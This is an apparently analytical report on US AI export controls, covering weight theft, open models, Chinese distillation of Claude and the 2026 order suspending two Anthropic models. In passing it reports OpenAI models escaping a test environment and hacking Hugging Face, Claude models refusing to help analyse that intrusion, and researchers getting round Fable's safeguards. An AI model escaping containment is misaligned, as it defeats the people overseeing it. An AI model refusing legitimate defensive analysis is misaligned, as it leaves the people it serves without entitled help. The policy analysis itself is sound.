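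Companies may be slow to challenge the rule in court, because those that would gain most from a challenge also need BIS's permission for their next shipment. Foreign governments can object more freely. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Malaysia has been more cooperative. Its trade ministry said the country would not let anyone use it to get around export controls, and its minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

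### Can conditions on chips replace a control on weights?

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled weights that American companies wanted to send abroad and weights that foreign companies trained on American chips. Conditions on chips can replace part of the second control. Somebody must now get a licence before a Chinese company can train a large model on rented American chips outside the United States. BIS could refuse the licence or, as it already does for cloud operators that buy H200s, limit where the weights may go. Preventing a training run is also more reliable than tracking the weights afterwards.

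These conditions do almost nothing to control the export of models that American developers train in the United States. The commitments on H200s apply to models that Chinese cloud operators and their customers train, and the November rule applies to foreign data centres. An American developer that trains a model in Texas could send the weights to an ordinary company in Brazil, or even in China, without being covered by either. The AI Diffusion Rule was mainly meant to protect such weights, because the strongest closed models are American.

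Even for models trained abroad, the conditions lose most of their effect once training is over. BIS can cut off a data centre's supply of chips, and the operator can cut off a tenant, but neither can recall the weights. A company that wanted only one model therefore has little reason to fear either penalty once it has the weights.

If the rule succeeds, it will also make the control that BIS removed more useful. Renting was probably the cheapest lawful way for Chinese developers to train large models on the best chips. Without it, some will turn to smuggled or Chinese-made chips, or apply for H200s. Others will be more tempted to steal an American model's weights or train on its answers, and the November rule makes neither harder.

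## Stolen weights and openly published models

Developers' own security limits what export controls on model weights can achieve, because a licence requirement does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. The controls also achieve little for any model that an openly published one can match, since BIS cannot recall weights that a company has already put online.

The AI Diffusion Rule's security standards covered only model weights that companies stored abroad. They did not apply to a developer that kept every copy in the United States, because it had exported nothing.

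### What there is to steal

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, described four targets for thieves in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

| Target | What the thief still needs | Theft that Toner cites |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Chips to run the model | None |
| Algorithmic secrets (model designs, training recipes, know-how) | Chips and data to train a model | An intruder took some from OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 |
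| Training data | Chips and methods to train a model | Hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a data supplier, in April 2026 |
| Chip designs | A leading-edge chip factory | Linwei Ding took files on Google's AI chips in 2022 and 2023 |

Toner ranks model weights first among targets for theft, although they are hard to smuggle out because the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Many algorithmic secrets, by contrast, fit in a sentence or two. Chip designs are less useful to a thief because the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all the factories that could make the chips. Ding's trial ended in January 2026 with the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

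A control on weights would not have covered anything taken in these three cases. Stolen methods may also weaken chip controls for longer than a stolen model does, because a developer can reuse them for every later model.

### How well developers guard their weights

RAND (2024) identified 38 ways an attacker might obtain model weights and estimated how likely attackers of different strengths were to succeed. For one of these methods, it put the chance of success below 20% for an amateur and above 80% for the most capable states. RAND also proposed five levels of security, one for each class of attacker. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 3 should be able to resist criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 5 is for a company that is a top-priority target of one of the most capable states.

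RAND's near-term advice included keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and paying outsiders to test the defences. Few companies did these things in May 2024, although RAND thought all of them were feasible within a year. Some of the protection needed against the strongest states was not yet feasible.

Two and a half years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that companies at this level can probably withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by the commentator attacksurfaceai,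 also puts the leading developers at roughly level 3. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, puts most of them between levels 2 and 3. None of these estimates comes with a published audit.

Anthropic's own security standard had a similar limit. The company promised strong protection against most attackers but excluded state programmes that specifically target it, according to ailabwatch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety plans.

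ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that there is no public evidence that Chinese hackers have taken either company's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed. Companies have also been slow to notice other security failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some contractors used Anthropic's models without permission in spring 2026, through an opening that lasted several weeks, and that the company learned of it from an outside tip. The contractors took no weights and did not breach the company's core networks.

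A rival also needs to succeed against only one developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies have equally good models and that each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft within three years is:

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%

The figure falls to 37% if all three companies halve their yearly risk to 5%, but only to 46% if just two of them do. A developer's spending on security therefore achieves much less when its competitors don't match it.

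Anthropic has improved its security, but doing so has slowed its other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a programme, begun in April, that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. The company also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Both measures are close to what RAND recommended in 2024. Anthropic said they also address a newer concern, that AI models themselves might break out of its systems or attack them from outside. According to ynet, the company has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens more employees to security work.

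Export licensing rules do not make developers spend money this way. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would include security requirements for weights and infrastructure, according to The Decoder. Such a law would probably do more to prevent theft than reinstating 4E091 would, if it required a high enough security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for level 5, which assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

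### The exclusion for published technology

The EAR do not apply to technology and software that a company has made available to the public without restricting how people pass it on. BIS could narrow this exclusion for future American models, but a new rule would not remove the copies that people already have. It would also have little effect on Chinese developers, who publish from outside the United States and have produced the strongest open models.

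### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese models released in 2026 made this a practical problem. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face asked Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable to help it investigate, but both refused because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to help analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruder's actions without sending sensitive data outside the company, as Commey recounts.

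No export rule required those refusals, but Alex Stamos, a security executive, blamed White House restrictions. Anthropic had added a stricter safeguard to Fable when it settled its June dispute with the government. Hugging Face also had few alternatives. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, quote Daniel Remler of CNAS, who said that the other open models with comparable coding ability, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, were Chinese too.

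Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. In a joint British and American evaluation, the model was well behind the best closed models at cyberattacks but completed a simulated network intrusion once in ten attempts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* also found that open models trailed the leading models in simulated intelligence and weapons work but often had worrying abilities.

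If an American model is no better than China's Kimi K3, requiring a licence to export its weights would deny a Chinese company almost nothing, but the American developer would still lose sales. For example, a bank in Brazil that wanted to run a model on its own computers might choose Kimi K3 instead.

The faster open models catch up, the sooner a control on a stronger model stops being useful. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models matched closed ones after four to seven months. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A six-month lead can still matter because each new American model restores it. But a licensing system that took three months to decide which models to control would use up half of that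 time.

Chip controls still have some effect after a model's weights are published, because running the model still takes chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Even if 16 are enough, the number in the user's test described earlier, a small hospital can download the weights but can't run the model.

### How far the comparison with encryption holds

Woodward and Rogoyski see the failed encryption controls of the 1990s as a warning about open models. They point to the ease of copying, pressure from industry, and experts' ability to take their knowledge to whichever country offers the best pay and computers.

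Export controls on a model no better than Kimi K3 would closely resemble the earlier controls on strong encryption. Those controls kept American companies from exporting encryption freely while the same knowledge circulated abroad. The companies lost business, and anyone determined to get the technology still could.

The comparison with encryption fits the best closed models less well. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from a paper without another training run. The weights therefore stay secret as long as the developer can protect the file. The commercial pressure also differs, because software companies wanted to sell encryption abroad, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make money by keeping their weights and selling access.

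Other companies have reasons to campaign for openness. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a joint statement supporting open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published, and argued the opposite in Washington that week. In a separate letter, 179 founders and companies asked the government to distinguish between a service that a foreign adversary operates and a published file that Americans run on their own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the same distinction, and advise countries that rely on open models to keep their own copies in case a government cuts off downloads.

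The biggest difference from encryption is that running models takes scarce chips, but that need shrinks as models age. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years, partly because smaller models could do the same work. People already run compressed open models on ordinary computers. If the trend continues, abilities that take a rack of AI chips today will, in a few years, spread almost as easily as encryption did.

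Satellite navigation may be a better precedent for closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny the service in a crisis. Nobody could copy the satellites, but Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived its old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The American advantage lasted much longer than it had with encryption, but it ended because even allies did not want to depend on a service Washington could switch off.

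### Who loses when a model is withheld

Commey compares four ways to release a model that is useful for both attack and defence. The developer can keep it behind controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. A licence requirement for weights is closest to controlled access.

If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not change what that state can do. In Commey's model, publishing with safeguards is then better than control when:

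added benefits + harm that defenders prevent − added misuse > discount rate × irreversible loss

The terms on the left are yearly amounts. The irreversible loss occurs once, and it is included because nobody can recall a published model. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.35 for the discount rate and 0.38 for the loss, the right side is 0.13. Suppose ordinary users would gain 0.2 a year and defenders would prevent 0.3 of harm. Publication is then better if added misuse, mostly by criminals who could not otherwise get such a model, stays below about 0.37.

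Giving defenders a head start works only if they are quick. In the model, the chance that a defender has protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute or the developer publishes is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defender's yearly rate of deployment, λ is the adversary's yearly rate of finding a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's baseline rates (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With a slow defender (μ = 0.5) and a fast adversary (λ = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer head start barely raises that figure.

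Commey tested 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, and controlled access in 18%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen, and with wider ranges controlled access came out best in 32%. Commey also assumes that the adversary and the defenders find substitutes independently, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. Because the values are illustrative rather than measured, the model is more useful for identifying what governments need to measure than for choosing a policy.

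Gomes reaches a more definite conclusion without a formal model, arguing that restricting open models drives their users to unsupervised services and smuggled hardware unless governments offer a supervised alternative. The evidence includes AI chip smuggling and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that their employees were using banned AI tools. This evidence is indirect, because neither example involves a restriction on weights, and employees' use of banned tools is a poor guide to how a weapons programme would behave.

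Gomes would leave weights open and put the controls in hardware. Chips would keep verifiable records of large training runs and limit work on unidentified computers, under an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. These controls would apply when somebody runs or retrains a published model, which no rule on weights can do. But all chipmakers, including Huawei, would have to build in the same checks, and Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use are a problem.

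### China's draft controls

In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on AI technologies, including models. The draft exempts technology already public, much as US law does, so it would not restrict the published versions of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. That exemption alone would not cover their unpublished successors.

Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models from Chinese companies, for example if somebody used one to attack Chinese interests. If it did, the best open models would probably fall further behind the best closed ones. More models would then be worth protecting with an American control on weights, and the control would protect each of them for longer. But a company in Hugging Face's position would have fewer models to fall back on.

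## Distillation: copying abilities through a model's answers

A developer that cannot get an American model's weights can ask the model questions and train its own model on the answers. Only text leaves the United States, so export controls on chips and weights don't apply. US export rules have also generally not covered using a model through an app or API.

### How distillation works

Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner. A stronger "teacher" model helps to train a weaker "student". A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a token w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum over all tokens as small as possible:

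−Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might assign "Canberra" a probability of 95% and "Sydney" 4%. The student learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Oslo.

An API customer normally sees only the token the teacher generated. The sum then reduces to −log q(w) for that token, which is the same loss developers minimise when they train on any other text. Distilling through an API therefore amounts to training on text generated by a stronger model.

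Distillers want the teacher's final answers, but its step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable because a student that learns to reason well improves at many tasks at once. Distillers also ask the teacher to invent practice tasks or grade the student's attempts at them. Grades are needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked.

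AI companies distil their own models. Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models, for example, learn from its larger ones. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and the companies mostly accept it. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid training a competing model on their models' answers in their terms of service.

### What the developers disclosed

All three companies published evidence in February 2026 that Chinese developers were crossing that line, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work in a memo to the House committee on China. Google described such campaigns in a report on threats to its services.

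Anthropic made the most detailed accusation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that hide their customers' identities.

On 10 September, Anthropic published much larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers campaigns by seven Chinese developers.

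| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
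| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain some of the growth. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records itself.

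Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and kept at least some of them for training. Beijing has its own reasons to dislike this practice, since one Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, unknowingly sent an American company surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

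Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing cheaper competitors, and it has long supported chip controls. But it based its attributions on specific evidence, including account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's second report, the NSA, CISA and FBI described similar campaigns against several American companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Large-scale distillation almost certainly took place, but it is much less clear how much the Chinese models gained from it.

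DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's accusations when Liu reported them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

### How many chips distillation needs

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says that Chinese developers' rapid progress has made the controls look ineffective, but that much of this progress came from American models. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls restrict distillation as well as ordinary training. IAPS repeats the second point, citing Anthropic. Neither estimates how much computing power this requires.

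The formula given earlier for counting training operations allows a rough estimate. Suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges reported in February yielded 5,000 tokens of training text, or 80 billion in all. (NSA, CISA and FBI put the total taken from American models at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which also suggests thousands of tokens in each.) Suppose too that the student is the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which uses 48 billion weights for each token:

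6 × 4.8 × 10¹⁰ × 8 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

That is about 0.2% of the compute used to train LongCat-2.0 from scratch, and 100 H100s could do the training in a week. On the same assumptions, training on all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take about 2% of LongCat-2.0's training compute. A company could do that in just over eight days on 757 rented H100s, the most a data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence under BIS's November rule. If the exchanges were ten times as long, as some coding sessions are, training on them would take about 20% of LongCat-2.0's compute.

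Reinforcement learning needs more chips, because the student has to make all the attempts itself. A round of 50,000 tasks, with 100 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 3.8 × 10²² operations, counting two per weight per token to produce the attempts and six to learn from them. Ten rounds would take about 4% as many operations as training LongCat-2.0, and probably a larger share of the chip time, since chips work less efficiently when they generate text.

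In distillation, the teacher model runs on the American developer's chips. At its peak, Alibaba had nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day. If each answer was 5,000 tokens long and Claude ran at the speed measured in the Kimi K3 test described earlier, producing the answers would have required about 19,000 H200s. Even at ten times that efficiency, it would have required about 1,900, more than twice the November threshold for rented computing. Alibaba was in effect using American chips, but this use didn't count toward any export limit.

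Anthropic's claim that extraction itself requires advanced chips is therefore weak, at least at the scale it reported in February. The better argument is that distillation improves a model that somebody has already trained. Toner explains that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot copy a whole model. A developer that wants a strong student model must first train a strong base model. That training takes nearly all of the operations in the estimates above, and chip controls restrict it directly.

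A company could also avoid training a base model by downloading an open-weight one, such as Kimi K3, and distilling Claude's answers into it. K3 uses more weights per token than LongCat-2.0, so this would take more compute than the estimate, but still far less than training a new model would. Chip controls therefore do more to stop China's leading developers from building better base models than to stop smaller companies from improving existing ones.

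FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, starts from the same facts as Anthropic but describes distillation as a loophole that lets China get around the chip controls. The two descriptions are compatible, because if Chinese developers rely on answers from American models to keep up, their lack of chips is holding them back and distillation is offsetting part of the controls' effect.

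### How much of China's progress it explains

In April 2026 Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason Chinese developers were so close behind American ones. Toner also cited "genuinely innovative" Chinese scientists and engineers and the theft of methods, data and chip designs. Toner warned against measures aimed only at distillation, because such measures could make American products harder to sell or take staff away from detecting cyberattacks.

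The three agencies took a much stronger view in September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies said distillation had narrowed the performance gap and cut the companies' research and computing costs. They called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the data.

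The agencies based their conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone proves little. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, Alibaba's would total about 755 billion tokens, far fewer than the 35 trillion Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. But a small amount of well-chosen text can change a model a great deal late in training, when developers teach it to reason, write code and use tools, and the campaigns concentrated on those skills. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation significantly improved these skills with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected. It also found that a student model could become more useful for dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either.

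IAPS gives two reasons for doubt. A teacher's answers can fail to improve the student if they clash with what it has already learned, and distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. The second reason has looked weaker since September, when Anthropic reported that Z.ai had Claude judge its models' outputs and that Xiaomi used Claude to produce data for reinforcement learning.

MiniMax's behaviour suggests that distillation helps a developer most in staying close behind the leader. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copying this quickly can keep a developer close, but it is less help in overtaking the leader, because there is then no better model to copy. According to the online journal Just Security, the Brookings Institution takes the moderate position that large-scale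 distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to American performance with far less computing power. The evidence fits that view, and Toner's, better than it fits the agencies' claim.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable 5?

Kimi K3 is the most consequential case because anyone can download it. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable model available to the general public.

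Anthropic's report two days later supports only part of this. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, which released K3 in the second half of July. But in the one ten-day period that Anthropic describes, the vast majority of nearly 300,000 forwarded requests went to Opus, a less capable model. Anthropic also wrote that only one of the distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. It did not identify that case, but Z.ai was the only company it described as targeting Fable.

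Both accounts could be true. Moonshot might have bought records of Fable's answers from a reseller in a way Anthropic could not trace, or the agencies might have intelligence that Anthropic lacked. The agencies did not say how much Fable data Moonshot took or how they knew.

Parts of the advisory are also careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either model came out, although later versions of V3 could have used them. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes one that OpenAI had published for anyone to download and build on. There is good evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but the claim that Fable was a significant source for Kimi K3 relies mainly on the agencies' own statements.

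The answer affects which defences would have worked. If K3 learned mostly from Fable, Anthropic could have slowed Moonshot by vetting customers for its newest model. If K3 learned mostly from Opus, Anthropic would have had to vet customers for a model that many ordinary businesses use. In either case, when Moonshot published K3, it released in an open model what it had learned from closed American ones. Anthropic had warned of this in February, noting that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards of the model it learned from.

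### Blocking distillation at the source

Developers can make distillation harder without an export rule. Anthropic now looks for coordinated accounts, makes some customers prove their identity, and has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Such measures have had some success. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's safeguards made the answers too poor. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards Z.ai's staff judged weaker.

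As with the theft of weights, one developer's defences achieve less when its competitors don't match them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore share information about suspected campaigns, but Toner reports that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing because it might break antitrust law. Toner wants the Justice Department to issue guidance that such cooperation is lawful.

Stricter checks also burden honest customers. A company testing its own software may send thousands of similar requests, much as a distiller does. The three agencies advise developers who suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training. A wrongly suspected customer would then receive slightly worse answers without knowing why.

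### Using chips to punish copying

Some analysts want the government to link the two controls directly by cutting off chips to companies that copy American models. IAPS proposes that the committee that maintains the Entity List consider adding developers that distil without permission. A listing would in effect ban most American exports to them. IAPS argues that the developers knew they were breaking the rules and went ahead because the expected consequences were trivial compared with the gain.

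Its reasoning amounts to a simple condition. A threat deters distillation if:

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > benefit of distilling

If distillation saves a developer a hypothetical $200 million and the chance of being listed is one in four, the listing must cost the developer more than $800 million to be a financial deterrent.

A listing may not hurt a Chinese developer much. BIS already presumes denial for sales of the best chips to China. The H200 is the main exception, but Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia did earn $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, so a listed company would still lose some supply. But a stricter general chip ban leaves less for a listing to take away from a company that distils, so in this respect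 chip controls weaken a model control.

A listing alone also would not stop a company from sending questions to Claude or renting chips, because BIS has generally not treated either as an export to the customer. It would probably do more harm to suppliers and affiliates outside China, which can otherwise buy many American goods freely. IAPS adds that cloud providers and chip distributors would take a listing as a warning to be careful with the company.

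IAPS's second proposal, sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, could do more damage to a developer's business. The law requires the president to impose at least five of twelve sanctions on foreigners who knowingly steal important trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. It also covers those who give a thief significant support, so it could reach the resellers. The government first used the law in February 2026. To apply it here, a court would first have to accept that answers a company sells to the public can together be a trade secret, which IAPS acknowledges would be a new interpretation.

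### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), numbered H.R. 8283, would build the link between copying and chips into law. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. In its original form, it worked as follows:

- Within 180 days, the State Department and the agencies that oversee export policy would work out which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied fraudulent accounts for them.
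- The State Department would publish a list of the attackers.
- Within 210 days, the committee behind the Entity List would have to vote on whether to add companies found to have carried out or helped with attacks after that first assessment.
- The president could freeze the American assets of companies on either side of that date.

The bill would require a vote, but the vote would not have to result in a listing. The vote would concern only later attacks, so Alibaba and the others would have a chance to stop before it applied to them. That may be sensible if the aim is to change their behaviour rather than punish what they have already done.

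The bill defines an attack as taking a closed model's abilities without permission, in order to build or improve another model, by bypassing access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms of service that forbid it. Investigators could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the requests. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in general but calls the definition too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service, which AI companies write themselves. As introduced, the bill could apply to any foreign organisation that breaks those terms, so a French university that trained a small research model on Claude's answers might count as an attacker.

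The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The next day, the White House science office issued a memorandum on foreign distillation of American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The House committee on China went further in a report that month, urging Congress to have the Commerce Department treat the practice as industrial espionage and consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

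The bill has made little visible progress since then. In June, Huizenga tried to attach it to the annual defence bill through *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). Congressional leaders cleared three export-control measures for the final package in December, but H.R. 8283 was not among them. All three concern chips and chipmaking equipment.

A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on 22 October. Sponsored by Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) agree on a definition of distillation attacks with industry and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that NIST would have no deadline for writing the standards, but would have to publish them within a year of finishing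 them. IAPS had proposed something similar, mainly to help smaller model providers and resellers that lack the expertise to defend themselves. Standards could be useful because distillers move to the least protected service, but the providers that most need them could ignore them.

### Has the United States listed anyone for distillation?

BIS does not appear to have put any company on the Entity List for distillation. It came closest with DeepSeek. An interagency committee approved adding the company in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others, but the government held back the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). That decision came before the February disclosures. At the time, American officials' public complaints about DeepSeek concerned its support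 for the Chinese military and its attempts to obtain chips through shell companies.

When the delay became public in June 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian objected to the list, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now*.

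BIS resumed adding companies to its export blacklist on 24 November, when it listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies tied to Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they were listed because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had measured, but BIS listed only the subsidiary, and for reasons unrelated to copying models.

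Lawfare (2026) doubts that the US government has enough leverage to affect Chinese AI much, or that the Trump administration would risk its relations with Beijing over distillation. The history of the DeepSeek listing supports the second doubt. China controls most of the rare earth minerals that American chip and defence companies need, so it can retaliate against a listing. Until Washington is willing to accept that retaliation, Chinese developers have little reason to fear losing chips for copying American models.

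## The June 2026 order to license access to two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against a running AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days.

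### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations could use it, for defensive work under Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme.

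The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, based on a copy Bloomberg saw.

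Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied to a programmer in Toronto, an Indian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because the order took effect at once, the company disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its older models stayed available.

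### What is known about the reason

Most of the public information about the reason for the order comes from Anthropic, the press and a former official. Anthropic wrote that researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and that the government acted after learning of their report. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to S&P Global (2026).

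Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. In his view, the weakness could have given users a working cyber weapon.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of it. Anthropic later reported that every weaker model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. If so, the order denied foreign attackers only what they could get from a Chinese model. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest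 in the result.

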